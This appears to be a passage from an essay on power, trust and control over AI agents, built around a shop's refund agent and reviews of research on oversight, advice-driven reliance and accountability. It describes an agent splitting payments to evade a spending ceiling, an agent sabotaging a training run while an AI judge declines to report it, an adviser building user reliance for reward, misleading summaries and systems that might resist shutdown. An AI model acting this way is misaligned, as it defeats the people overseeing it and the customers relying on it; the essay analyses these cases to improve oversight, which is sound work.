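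An entity can contain others. In their example, a delivery company sets constraints for its drivers, such as a route and a schedule, and offers incentives, such as a bonus for meeting a target. The drivers control their own movements and decide the rest. The employee is in a similar position to the company, except that she can set constraints but has no known bonus to offer that the agent would value.

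Chin and colleagues draw a vague boundary between systems that set their own goals and systems that don't. They deny that a thermostat sets its own goals, but they describe a "smart" heater that burns out as having lost the ability to set goals. Observers can also invent a goal after the fact. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy, and Chin and colleagues say it was presumably optimising for appearing helpful. If it had refused everyone a discount, someone could have said it was trying to save money.

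A stricter test is to change a restriction and see whether the system reaches the same result by another route. Dahl's measure, M, can record the outcome. Suppose the agent withholds single payments above $200 every time when the ceiling is in place and 10% of the time when it isn't. For that response, M = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But if the agent splits each blocked payment into smaller ones, the employee has changed only how it pays. Customers receive the same totals as before, so M for "the customer gets no more than $200 in total" is zero.

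The functional view seems the best of the three for designing oversight, because it draws attention to such detours and doesn't require a theory of will. The instrument view is still better for deciding who should answer for the agent. The two views are compatible, since a company can be answerable for conduct it didn't choose in detail.

Calling the agent a party doesn't give people a way to control it. Engineers usually understand control as a feedback loop, in which a device compares a result with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. That definition suits a thermostat, but it is little help in describing a person who must answer for what an intelligent system does. A socio-technical approach focuses on which agent, human or technical, has the power to influence another before, during or after an event. This is close to the relational accounts of power, but it lacks explicit mechanisms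 for power over nonhuman intelligent systems. A governance approach focuses on which institutions supervise conduct. Research on the oversight of autonomous weapons combines all three approaches, and the shop could do the same.

| Level | Before the agent acts | While it acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Payment ceiling in the software | Automatic stop after an unusual run of payments | Comparing refunds with targets |
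| Socio-technical | Written instructions, training for the employee | Employee questions or blocks a decision | Employee reopens cases and revises the instructions |
| Governance | Managers decide which claims the agent may handle | Managers can suspend the agent | The shop explains refusals to a regulator or court |

Combining the levels adds accountability, which a technical limit doesn't provide. A payment ceiling restricts the agent without obliging anyone to explain why a customer went unpaid. But the arrangement in the socio-technical row still depends on the employee's attention and on instructions the agent may get around, so combining the levels only partly makes up for the lack of mechanisms.

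### How many responses a controller needs

To hold an outcome steady, a controller also needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in 1956. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system, which must be powerful enough for a blizzard and must measure the temperature more than once a year.

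To see why the law holds, suppose customers bring the shop four kinds of complaint: a broken item, a late parcel, a wrong size and a double charge. The shop wants the same outcome each time, a satisfied customer. Assume that no single response produces the same outcome for two different complaints. For example, a new blender satisfies the customer whose blender broke but not the one who was charged twice. An agent with four suitable responses can satisfy every customer. If it has only two, it must use the same response for at least two kinds of complaint, and by assumption the outcomes will differ. In general, *d* disturbances and *r* responses leave at least *d*/*r* different outcomes, so reaching a single outcome takes at least as many responses as disturbances.

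The employee is in the same position with the agent, whose actions are the disturbances she has to deal with. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can take 16 kinds of action and she considers them equally likely. She would need four yes-or-no questions to identify the next one, so her uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If she withdraws permissions until four kinds remain, it falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It would reach zero only if she allowed a single kind of action, and then a much simpler program could do the job.

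The remaining 2 bits measure the range of actions still open to the agent, which is also the range the employee still has to handle. This measure doesn't assume that the agent is free. If the employee has two ways of correcting the agent, and each gives a different outcome for each of the agent's four possible actions, at least 4/2 = 2 outcomes remain possible, or 1 bit.

A pause button can stop all 16 kinds of action with one response. This doesn't contradict the law of requisite variety, because the law assumes that a response has different outcomes for different disturbances, and pausing has the same outcome for all of them. That outcome is only that no wrong payment leaves the shop, so pausing doesn't help customers who are waiting for their money.

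The figure of 2 bits also understates how much the agent's behavior can vary. One permitted kind of action might be "refund up to $200", which covers 20,000 amounts in whole cents. The agent can also combine actions. If it takes three steps and each is equally likely to be any of the four kinds, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, or 6 bits. The split payment was such a sequence, and each of its steps was within the rules.

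The benefit shrinks when the actions aren't equally likely. If the four remaining kinds already made up 99% of what the agent did, and the other twelve shared the last 1% equally, her uncertainty was only about 2.1 bits to begin with, and withdrawing the permissions removed about a tenth of a bit. Bits measure how varied the agent's conduct is, not how much harm it does, so this could still be her most valuable restriction if one of the rare actions was sending money to a stranger's account.

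Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do in operation. Withdrawing permissions reduces what it will do but can leave its capabilities unchanged. The employee's restriction makes the agent more predictable, but it also makes it harder to satisfy customers. If customers bring 16 kinds of problem and the agent may use only four responses, the same arithmetic gives at least 16/4 = 4 different outcomes, some of which will disappoint customers.

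### Loss of control as failing to set or reach goals

Chin and colleagues use requisite variety as one part of a broader account of control. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Writers on AI usually describe loss of control as a failure to constrain an AI system, but Chin and colleagues think this omits what people want control for. Their definition covers more than keeping a system's behaviour within limits, so it is clearer to call what they define "being in control".

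They name four requirements, and the shop could fail any of them:

- It must be able to set and change its goals. It fails if the supplier has built in a refund policy that the shop can't alter.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It fails if the employee sees only a tidy summary of each case.
- It needs requisite variety. It fails if complaints arrive faster than anyone can handle them.
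- The goals of its parts must fit its own. It fails if the agent closes cases quickly while the shop wants customers to come back.

Whether someone is in control depends on the person and the goal. A driver who steals a truckload of parcels is in control of his plan, while the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries. Someone may also lose control of a lower-level goal without losing control of higher ones. Chin and colleagues note that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five.

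They also argue that one party's gain in control need not be another's loss. People can lose control to a disruption that nobody gains from, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Many companies could lose control at once if a shared AI service failed. By late 2025, three suppliers accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. These cases support only part of the claim, because they show parties losing control together. Emerson's account of mutual dependence is more helpful for understanding how parties can gain control together.

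The definition lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausibly" and "reliably". A shop that wanted 99% of refunds to be correct and reached 80% has failed, but it could declare 80% good enough and be in control again. Chin and colleagues are generous when they say that Google DeepMind can count as in control because it is making progress towards artificial general intelligence, although people dispute what that goal means and the company may never reach it. They also insist that control comes in degrees, but their formal definition gives only a yes or no for each pair of goal and system.

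For a study of power, the larger gap is that the definition hardly addresses where goals come from. Bakers whose employer has taught them to want Saturday work can set that goal and reach it every week. By this definition they are in control, even though Lukes would say their employer has power over them. Chin and colleagues discuss AI systems that shift people's goals, but they count this as lost control only when the new goals conflict with higher ones. They also leave for later work cases where several parties adjust to one another's moves, as an overseer and an agent usually do.

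### Sanctions with no clear counterpart

Employers steer people with consequences as well as constraints. An employee tempted to approve a dubious refund knows she could lose her job for it. DeBardeleben calls the absence of this pressure in AI systems "accountability asymmetry". When an agent does harm, the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it, not on the component that selected the action. The consequences he mentions involve careers, professional standing, prison and limits on future authority. The table compares these with the nearest equivalents for the refund agent.

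| What steers the employee | Why it works on her | Nearest equivalent for the agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | She would lose her income | The shop stops using it | A livelihood to protect |
| Loss of professional standing | Others would be less willing to employ her | Poor results in the supplier's tests | A reputation it cares about (the supplier bears the loss) |
| Prison | She would lose her liberty | None | Liberty to lose |
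| Reduced authority | She would lose work she values | Fewer permissions | A reason to take care beforehand |

DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, and the run would finish with the underlying fault hidden. A scientist considering the same shortcut knows that she may have to bear the consequences. The agent does not have to bear them, so it may predict every one and still take the shortcut if the people who deployed it reward finished runs.

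Developers penalise unwanted behaviour in training, which looks like punishment but works by changing the system so that it acts differently afterwards. The baker comes in on Saturday because he foresees being dismissed if he doesn't, and this requires no such change in him. A shop could also write into the agent's instructions that errors will lead to deletion. A fall in the error rate would show that the sentence works as an instruction, but not whether the agent had anything to lose.

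DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might come to care about staying in operation. He doubts that this would make them safer, because a system with strong reasons to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide its defects. People, too, sometimes conceal mistakes to keep their jobs. He argues his case without measurements, so his paper can't show how much deterrence contributes to good human work, though fear of dismissal probably prevents few honest mistakes.

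DeBardeleben agrees with much of the obvious objection to his view, which is that nobody tries to deter an autopilot, and that holding its maker and the airline responsible works. But liability affects the agent only through what the organisation does beforehand. If the shop is liable for wrong refusals, it still needs a way to stop one before the customer gives up. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A second AI model may not be independent enough for this. In one of Anthropic's simulated cases, an agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

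Under Emerson's equations, the shop has no power over an agent that wants nothing, because such an agent doesn't depend on the shop. The employee still has plenty of control over the agent, since she can pause it or withdraw its permissions at any moment, but that control doesn't come from the agent depending on her. The shop does depend on the agent, because one employee can't settle 1,000 requests a day without it.

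## How do automated systems gain power over the people who use or oversee them?

The shop's dependence on its refund agent gives the agent some power over the shop. Many other people depend on automated systems. A loan applicant needs a bank's software to rate her well, and a driver needs an app to send him passengers. Unlike the shop's employee, neither can pause the system.

### What power is for, how people use it and who holds it

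Automation can strengthen power without making any rule harsher. Lazar gives the example of a driver who misses a payment on a leased car. The lender normally has to go through a slow and unreliable debt collection process, but under an automated contract, software disables the car until the payments resume. Suppose losing the car would cost the driver $1,000, and the lender used to repossess it in three cases out of ten. Automation then raises the expected cost of not paying from $300 to $1,000, although the penalty is the same.

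Automation also lets fewer people affect more lives. Courts in several US jurisdictions have used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, had to choose one understanding of fairness over others, and that choice affected thousands of cases. As Lazar points out, before this, nobody could influence bail decisions so widely without going through legislatures or courts.

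Lazar objects to such power even when its holder means well. The people subject to it may lose some freedom, they stand below someone else in a hierarchy, and they have less collective say over how they live. He therefore asks what the power is for, whether its holders follow fair procedures, and whether they have the authority to use it. A refund agent could decide every request correctly and still fail on procedure if customers couldn't learn why it had refused them or ask anyone to reconsider.

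Lazar illustrates the question of authority with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could warn people who had been near an infected person, but they worked properly only with a protocol that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but couldn't support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar takes no position on whether they struck the right balance, but he argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made the decision.

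He doesn't apply the strictest standards to every use of power, so a shop can presumably set its refund policy without a vote. He also suggests that very complex systems may be unable to meet some procedural standards, because nobody can explain their decisions well enough. A fair procedure would then need a simpler system or a person who can look at the case afresh.

Lazar's closing definition of "power over" requires that one party can significantly affect the other "but not vice versa". This fits the case of the loan applicant, but not that of the shop's employee, who also has control over the agent.

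### When nobody answers for a decision

Domination is being subject to another's power when nobody holds that power to account. *Machine learning and power relations* (Maas, 2022) takes this idea from neo-republican philosophy and applies it to systems that learn from data. On this view, a benevolent dictator still dominates his subjects, because he could change his mind and they would have no way to stop him. This insecurity harms them even if he never mistreats anyone.

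To show that these systems give someone superior power, Maas uses the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition of dependence, under which one party depends on another if it needs the other's action or resource to reach a goal. In Maas's example, a bank uses software to predict which applicants will repay a loan. An applicant can't approve her own loan, so she depends on the bank and, through the software, on the people who built it. No single programmer has much influence over her, but the managers, programmers and bank together decide what data the software learns from, which errors are acceptable and how staff use the score.

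The argument also holds that nobody answers for this power. Suppose the bank refused most past applicants from one postal code. The software learns to reject new applicants from there, and if those rejections become training data, they reinforce the pattern. The applicant may never find out that other people's applications counted against her. The developers may not know either, since they didn't write a rule about postal codes and can't easily find one in the model.

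Maas claims only that this creates a potential for domination, which comes in degrees. It is worse if there is only one bank in town, or if the applicant needs the money to house her family rather than for spare cash. It is less severe if the bank makes one person responsible for everything the software produces. The bank can therefore reduce domination without anyone understanding the model. A customer who can make a named manager reconsider her case is in a better position than one who receives a perfect explanation but has no one to appeal to.

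Maas thinks it unrealistic to end domination by giving everyone equal power, because most people have neither the knowledge nor the wish to build such systems. She turns to accountability instead, with external audits as her institutional remedy. She doubts that internal checks are enough, since companies have used ethical guidelines as marketing. In the loan example, an outside auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in their postal code and compare the scores. Maas acknowledges that it is unclear what audits should involve and that legal liability doesn't settle who is morally responsible. An audit also does little for an applicant the bank has already refused, unless it lets the applicant reopen the case.

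Her other remedy is to design for contestation, which means inviting the people the system will affect to question decisions while developers are still making them. Residents could object to the use of their postal code before the bank refuses anyone. Early objections are especially useful for systems that are hard to inspect later, and they make it easier to identify who made a disputed choice. But these methods are often vague about whom to invite and how to weigh their views against the developers'. If the bank picks the participants and can ignore them, consulting them doesn't reduce its power.

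### An adviser that can only talk

The bank's software affects people through decisions. A more cautious organisation might limit a system to giving advice, so that a person takes every action and is free to ignore the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) shows mathematically how this safeguard can weaken. In its example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't reconstruct the route alone.

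Oberman uses ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At ε = 0 she always does what she would have done anyway, and at ε = 1 the adviser might as well be acting directly. The adviser's own messages can change ε:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and δ is 0, one message raises ε from 0 to 0.01 and a second raises it to 0.0199. Each message adds slightly less than the one before because less of her behaviour is still independent.

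In this model, a person's power is the most she can guarantee herself by following her best plan, even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. In Oberman's simplest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without an adviser, she always does the hard task. If she follows advice in 30% of rounds, a hostile adviser can send her to the easy task in all of those, so she can guarantee an average of only 0.7 per round. At 40% the guarantee falls to 0.6, so she loses as much control as the adviser gains in influence.

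The loss isn't always equal in more complicated cases, but giving an adviser more influence never increases what she can guarantee. An adviser she follows 40% of the time can bring about everything that one she follows 30% of the time can, because on the extra 10% it can recommend what she would have done anyway. It can therefore cause the same worst outcome, and may be able to cause a worse one.

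This measures exposure, so it falls even if the adviser is kind, much as Maas's benevolent dictator still dominates. Oberman accounts separately for the good a helpful adviser does.

#### When building reliance pays

An adviser can gain power without wanting it. Suppose its developer rewards it for the approval users give each message. Oberman assumes that people approve more of an adviser they already rely on, because they second-guess it less. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The second option lowers approval by 0.1 in that round, but the added reliance raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. The adviser values approval in each round at 95% of its value in the round before.

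In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message sent in the first round brings a gain in each of the 14 later rounds. These gains total 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102, so sending the message then produces a net gain.

With 16 rounds, only the first message is worth sending, and ε reaches just 1%. If the relationship has no end, however, the same adviser does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows it about 47% of the time. If it values each round at 99% of the one before, it continues until the person follows it about 90% of the time. A system that is harmless in short sessions can therefore be harmful in a long relationship, even with the same reward, and a test of short sessions would miss this.

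#### What the safeguards achieve

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring influence once, at launch | A correct figure for that day | Later messages can raise the influence |
| Limiting each message's effect to the current level of influence | Nothing, since every message passes | The build-up over many messages |
| A fixed cap on influence that the conversation can't change | A limit on how much of her guarantee the person can lose | Building influence up to the cap, and harm already done |
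| Regularly resetting the adviser's memory and the person's reliance | No reason to build reliance, if resets come often enough | Influence within a session, and harm already done |

The limit on each message fails because it rises with the adviser's influence, so it never blocks anything. If someone follows an adviser 30% of the time, the adviser can shift her behaviour by at most 30%, which the limit allows. Neither a cap nor a reset restores what she has already lost, such as a job the adviser persuaded her to leave and that she can't get back.

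Even a cap can guarantee very little over a long relationship. The person's loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the cap and γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the most she could gain over the whole relationship is 10, and a 5% cap limits her loss to 5. With γ at 0.95, the most she could gain and the limit on her loss are both 20, so the formula doesn't rule out losing all of it. The actual loss may be much smaller, but a designer who wants the guarantee needs a tighter cap for a longer relationship.

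All of this rests on strong assumptions:

- The person either follows the advice or does what she had already planned. She never uses it to form a third plan, such as inferring from a detour that there is traffic ahead.
- Her goals don't change, although persuasive advice may well change them.
- Her own skills don't fade. If they do, she loses more than the model counts, and neither a cap nor a reset prevents it.
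- The adviser can recommend anything she could have done by herself.
- Something outside the conversation can enforce the cap. In practice, the people enforcing it may rely on the same adviser.

The numbers are illustrative too, and Oberman doesn't measure how quickly real users come to rely on advice. In the calculation above, the most helpful answer adds no reliance, so the calculation doesn't cover reliance that an adviser earns by being right. Designers have to distinguish that from reliance gained by flattery. The model's most useful result, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that a check at launch can't guarantee a limit on a system's influence if the system's own messages can later increase it.

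### Changing a relationship from outside

Oberman's adviser gains influence within the conversation, but a company can also change a relationship in which it takes no visible part. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) examines AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. In February 2023, the company Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from its companion app, Replika. People who had talked to their companions for months or years found them "cold" or "distant", and some said they seemed like a different person. Character.AI tightened its filters in 2023 and 2024, and users found that familiar characters became evasive.

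Lange argues that personal relationships normally meet three conditions: each friend's contributions come from that friend, no outsider can rewrite how either of them behaves, and no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship supposedly continues. AI companions meet none of these conditions. A provider can change a companion's temperament overnight while keeping the conversation history, whereas parents can tell a nanny to be stricter about bedtime, or dismiss her, but can't change her temperament overnight.

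He calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". Whoever has it can change how the AI behaves without being answerable to the user within the relationship. The user can complain to Luka as a customer. She can also tell her companion that it has become cold, but the companion didn't make the change and can't undo it.

Lazar treats chatbots such as ChatGPT as fairly clear cases of systems that themselves exercise power over users, while Lange attributes this power to the company. The two claims are compatible, because a provider doesn't choose each sentence and may not be able to predict it, but can change or shut down the environment in which the system produces them.

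Lange argues that a provider does wrong when it designs a product to encourage expectations of commitment and care that nobody in the relationship can meet because of the provider's revision power. He doesn't think that power is wrong in itself, since a novelist can kill off a beloved character. This wrong is also distinct from domination, because a company with the same power might dominate its users without encouraging such expectations. If it does encourage them, it commits the wrong even if it never releases a bad update.

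Lange argues that the design produces the expectations even when users know they are talking to a commercial product, through remembered conversations, a named character and constant attention. This is plausible for someone who has confided in a companion for a year, but less so for someone who downloaded it last week.

He proposes that providers avoid promises they won't keep, such as "I'll always be here for you". Independent reviewers should examine updates that affect users' established relationships with the system, and the law or company policy should restrict how providers profit from the intimate things users tell it. Providers should also tell users before changing the system's personality, let them opt out of the change for a time, and help them move their data if the service closes.

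These proposals could conflict with safety. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering, and it began to validate harmful ideas. OpenAI reversed the update within days, using the same kind of power that Luka had used. A long notice period or a right to keep the old personality would have left some people with the harmful version. Urgent corrections probably need an exception, with a review afterwards to stop companies from calling every update urgent.

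Lange's moral argument doesn't cover most workplace software, which isn't presented as a friend. But the shop's employee faces part of the same problem. If the supplier updates the refund agent overnight, what she has learned about its mistakes may no longer be true, even though its name and screen haven't changed.

### Workers who answer to an algorithm

Workers on digital platforms often get jobs from software and depend on customers' ratings to get more. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman compared two of the largest platforms, which they call RideHail and FindWork. They took part as workers and customers over three years, and also drew on 189 interviews and archival records.

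RideHail's software assigned passengers to drivers according to factors such as distance, ratings, and how often the driver had accepted or cancelled rides. Drivers couldn't see how it made the match. They could refuse a ride, but refusing counted against them. FindWork gave freelancers more choice, since they could bid for projects such as designing a website. When a project ended, the customer scored the freelancer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the site displayed the average next to the freelancer's name.

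Freelancers could rate customers too, but this gave them little power because customers, unlike freelancers, didn't depend on their ratings. Freelancers told the researchers that they always gave perfect scores to show future customers they were easy to work with, and the site didn't let them sort customers by rating.

Cameron and Rahman found that workers still had some room to resist, especially before a task began, when customers could do little to monitor them. That room shrank during the task and again afterwards, so workers had to change their tactics at each stage. They could also influence the ratings through everyday dealings with customers, in ways the platforms couldn't always detect.

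Cameron and Rahman review earlier research and press reports that describe such tactics. Some ride-hailing drivers parked where the software could detect them but few passengers would request a ride, so that they qualified for guaranteed hourly pay. Others paid friends to book them, to improve their acceptance rate. Amazon delivery drivers hung their phones in trees near distribution centres to appear closer to the next job. Other workers complied, such as shoppers for the grocery service Instacart who used their own money to buy missing items elsewhere and keep customers happy.

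Observation and interviews are good at revealing such behaviour, which workers try to hide, but they can't show how common it is on other platforms. The tactics also leave most of the company's power in place. A driver who hangs a phone in a tree may get the next delivery, but he still needs the company as much as before, and the company can change its software once it notices. Some RideHail drivers, however, worked for up to four companies, which made them less dependent on any one company.

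Outsiders may also find it hard to see how much freedom a worker has. Uber, for example, promoted its drivers as independent entrepreneurs, but Rosenblat and Stark's nine-month study of those drivers, *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, found that the company had significant indirect control over how they worked.

### What the overseer gets to see

A platform judges its workers by ratings that the workers can influence. The shop's employee has a similar problem with the refund agent, because she judges it largely by its own reports. She needs the agent's information to find its mistakes, so she depends on it by the definition Maas uses.

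Suppose a customer writes that her blender arrived broken and attaches a photograph. The agent summarises the case as "return requested after the deadline" and recommends a refusal. The summary is true, but it omits the damage, which would have changed the employee's mind. Nothing on the employee's screen gives her a reason to overrule the agent. A fault in how the agent shortens emails would have the same effect as a deliberate omission.

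The system can also change the question the employee answers before she sees the case. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how software turns a person's need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, before anyone makes the final decision. In the shop, the agent might show a fraud risk of 80% beside a claim. The employee may then ask only whether 80% is too high, when she was supposed to decide whether the shop owes the customer money. Ji cites studies in which such outputs changed how decision-makers weighed the evidence.

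Distrusting the agent may not stop an employee from following it. Weggemans (2025), in *Computer Says No*, a dissertation on the authority of digital technology, describes a group of cycling tourists who followed a navigation app into an Amsterdam motorway tunnel. One of them had noticed the red signs and remembered thinking that cyclists weren't allowed there, but he followed the app anyway. This anecdote can't show how often people obey a machine against their own judgement, but Weggemans also cites research in which people relied on cues from a computer instead of searching carefully for information. An employee with 1,000 cases a day has even less time for such a search than the cyclist had.

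Another source of information would make her less dependent on the agent without reducing its permissions. The shop could let her read customers' original emails and photographs alongside the summaries. Separate software should choose some of these cases at random, because if the agent chooses them all, it can still leave out the ones with its worst mistakes.

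## Does control replace trust or support it?

A random sample of customers' emails would show the shop's employee some of the agent's mistakes, but she would still have to depend on the agent for most of the day's 1,000 cases. The shop could add controls until it no longer needed to trust the agent at all. This plan assumes that control can replace trust, but Möllering (2005) argues in *The Trust/Control Duality* that each presupposes the other. To see who is right, we need to know what trust does for the person who trusts and what a control adds to it.

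### Acting without knowing everything

Luhmann thought that trust, like power, lets people act without knowing everything that could happen. In his 1968 book on trust, the first half of *Trust and Power*, he starts from the problem that the future holds more possibilities than anyone can consider, and he remarks that a person with no trust couldn't get up in the morning.

The bakery owner can deal with this problem by threatening to dismiss the baker or by trusting him. The threat makes him more likely to come in on Saturday, so she can order the flour. If she trusts him, she orders the flour without doing anything to make him come, and just stops preparing for the possibility that he won't. Her trust goes further than her evidence, because his record of turning up can't guarantee that he will come this week.

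Distrust simplifies the future too, since a distrustful person expects harm and prepares for it. Luhmann thought distrust took more effort than trust. Someone who distrusts others needs more information but accepts it from fewer sources, and so depends more on each one. If the shop's employee ignores the agent's summaries, she has to read the original emails, and she can then judge the agent only by the 50 cases she has time to open.

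Luhmann also described trust in systems. People accept banknotes without knowing anybody at the central bank, and few could check how it works. He argued that trust in a system therefore includes trust that its internal controls work. On this view, the shop still has to trust after it adds controls to the refund agent, because the controls become part of what it trusts. But Luhmann was mainly interested in what trust achieves, so he has less to offer a manager who wants to know what she should believe about this agent before she leaves the refunds to it.

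### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi, the cognitive scientist whose definition of dependence Maas uses, has tried to list those beliefs with his colleague Rino Falcone. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, describe a client who leaves a task to a contractor. In the refund example, the shop is the client and the agent is the contractor. The shop trusts the agent with refunds if it

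- wants the day's requests settled,
- believes that the agent is able to settle them,
- believes that the agent will actually do so in time, and
- prefers this to other ways of getting the work done.

Trust is only the potential to rely on the agent. The shop must still decide to rely on it, which means planning for the agent to do the work instead of planning to do it by hand.

The second and third beliefs concern competence and willingness. If the contractor has a mind, the client must also believe that it intends to do the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi also allow delegation to things without minds, and they don't apply this condition to them. The shop can therefore use their model without deciding whether it makes sense to trust a machine. For the refund agent, "willingness" can mean that it tends to pursue the task the shop meant, rather than an easier one such as closing cases quickly.

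The economist Oliver Williamson thought people in business didn't need the word "trust", because calculating risk already covers everything useful in it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree that the word would be redundant if trust were just an estimated probability. Their counterexample is Mr Brown, an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her school. Mr Brown asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than the probability that the boy will attack her, and has no interest in the colour of the boy's car. A theory that contains only the final probability can't explain why some facts matter to him and others don't.

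The same problem arises with machines. Suppose two refund agents each decide 95% of claims correctly. One misreads dates, while the other reads everything accurately but refuses complicated claims because its training rewarded quick answers. The shop could improve the first agent by giving it the courier's delivery records, but that wouldn't help the second. Williamson could answer that the shop only needs separate probabilities for claims with confusing dates and for complicated claims. That's true, but the shop has to know something about why each agent fails before it can tell which claims to count separately.

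Castelfranchi and Falcone add that these beliefs can come from observation, reasoning, reputation, stereotypes and other people's reports, as well as from experience. A shop may trust a new agent because its supplier is well known, before the agent has handled any claims. That trust may be misplaced, since a supplier can have a good reputation for accounting software and know little about refunds.

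Trust comes in degrees, but the shop either delegates a claim to the agent or doesn't. How much trust is enough depends on what the shop stands to lose and how willing its managers are to take risks, so two shops with the same opinion of an agent can reasonably decide differently. The psychologist Morton Deutsch restricted trust to cases where a person could lose more than they could gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone think this restriction is arbitrary, because small risks also require trust, just less of it.

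### Making up for missing trust

Control can help a shop delegate to an agent it doesn't quite trust enough to rely on alone. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, distinguish trust in the agent from the overall trust the shop needs to rely on it. They argue that control is opposed to trust in the agent, since someone who fully trusted it to do the task unaided would see no need for control. But control adds to overall trust, because the shop can depend on the agent and the control together when it wouldn't depend on the agent alone.

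To put numbers on this, suppose that each correct decision saves the shop $5 in staff time and each wrong one costs it $150 in money and lost business. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the shop can expect the following result per claim:

0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $150 = −$2.75

So it shouldn't delegate. Now suppose the employee reviews decisions the next morning and reopens the wrong ones, which reduces the average cost of an error to $50. Leaving aside the cost of her time, the result becomes

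0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $50 = $2.25

and the shop can use the agent, although its opinion of the agent hasn't changed. In general, if a correct decision gains G and a wrong one loses L, delegating pays when the agent's chance of being right exceeds L/(L + G). The review lowers that threshold from 150/155, or about 96.8%, to 50/55, or about 90.9%. These figures leave out most of what Castelfranchi and Falcone mean by trust, but they show how a control can close a gap without anyone coming to think better of the agent.

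Control doesn't necessarily conflict with trust in the agent. A bank may require two signatures on every large payment because its insurer insists, and the manager who applies the rule may have complete confidence in the clerk who signs first. A control shows that the organisation isn't depending on the controlled party alone, but it doesn't prove that anyone distrusts that party.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also accept that control can increase trust in the agent itself, by making the agent more willing or more effective. Research on organisations supports this for people. In their review of that research, Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) report that people show more commitment and perform better when organisations combine control with efforts to build trust, because they understand the standards and expect to benefit from meeting them. They also warn that some forms of control may undermine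 trust. A bonus can't motivate a software agent, but clear standards might still help it. If the shop requires the agent to quote whatever the customer wrote about damage before it refuses a claim, it may overlook fewer reports of broken blenders.

But a record built up under control can mislead. A year of work under a $200 ceiling doesn't show how an agent would handle a $2,000 claim. If the shop wants to raise the ceiling, it would do better to first let the agent recommend larger payments and have the employee decide whether to approve them. This gives the shop evidence about the agent's judgement without putting the money at risk.

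### Preventing mistakes and limiting damage

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two kinds of control by purpose. "Pushing or influencing" control is meant to prevent violations and mistakes, while "safety, correction, or adjustment" control is meant to keep those that happen anyway from causing failure or damage. The second kind includes some of what Manheim and Homewood call oversight, such as reopening a refusal a day later.

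The shop influences the agent when it writes "look at the customer's photograph before refusing" in the instructions. It corrects the agent when it holds every payment over $100 for an hour so the employee can cancel the wrong ones. In the calculation above, influence changes how often the agent is right, and correction changes what an error costs. If better instructions raised the agent's accuracy from 95% to 98% and an error still cost $150, the expected result would be 0.98 × $5 − 0.02 × $150 = $1.90 per claim. Adding the morning review, which lowers the cost of an error to $50, would raise the result to 0.98 × $5 − 0.02 × $50 = $3.90.

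Prevention and correction can't always replace each other. The shop can't undo a refusal that has already lost it a customer, so it has to prevent such refusals. Other errors have to be corrected after they happen, because nobody thought to write an instruction that would prevent them.

When people do the work, a single control often both catches errors and makes them more careful. A clerk who knows that someone will review his refusals in the morning, for example, takes more care over them. The refund agent has no job to protect, so the review only catches its errors. A shop that replaces its clerks with an agent and keeps the same review may therefore lose the added care, even though the procedure hasn't changed.

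Influence also works badly when the shop and the agent understand the task differently. Falcone and Castelfranchi call a delegation "closed" when the client specifies every action, as in "send $40 to this account", and "open" when the client specifies only the result, as in "settle this complaint". Clients need open delegation because they can't know the details of each case in advance, but more intelligent and autonomous contractors obey less passively. A contractor may give "critical help", reaching the result the client wanted by a different plan.

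The split payment that got around the $200 ceiling fits this description, since the customer received what the shop owed her. If the shop treats this as cheating, it may stop delegating to the agent and lose its useful improvisations along with the harmful ones. It seems better to find out first what the ceiling was for. The split payment did little harm if the shop meant the ceiling to catch typing errors, but if the shop wanted the employee to look at every large refund, the agent defeated the rule's purpose while doing its job.

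### Control needs trust of its own

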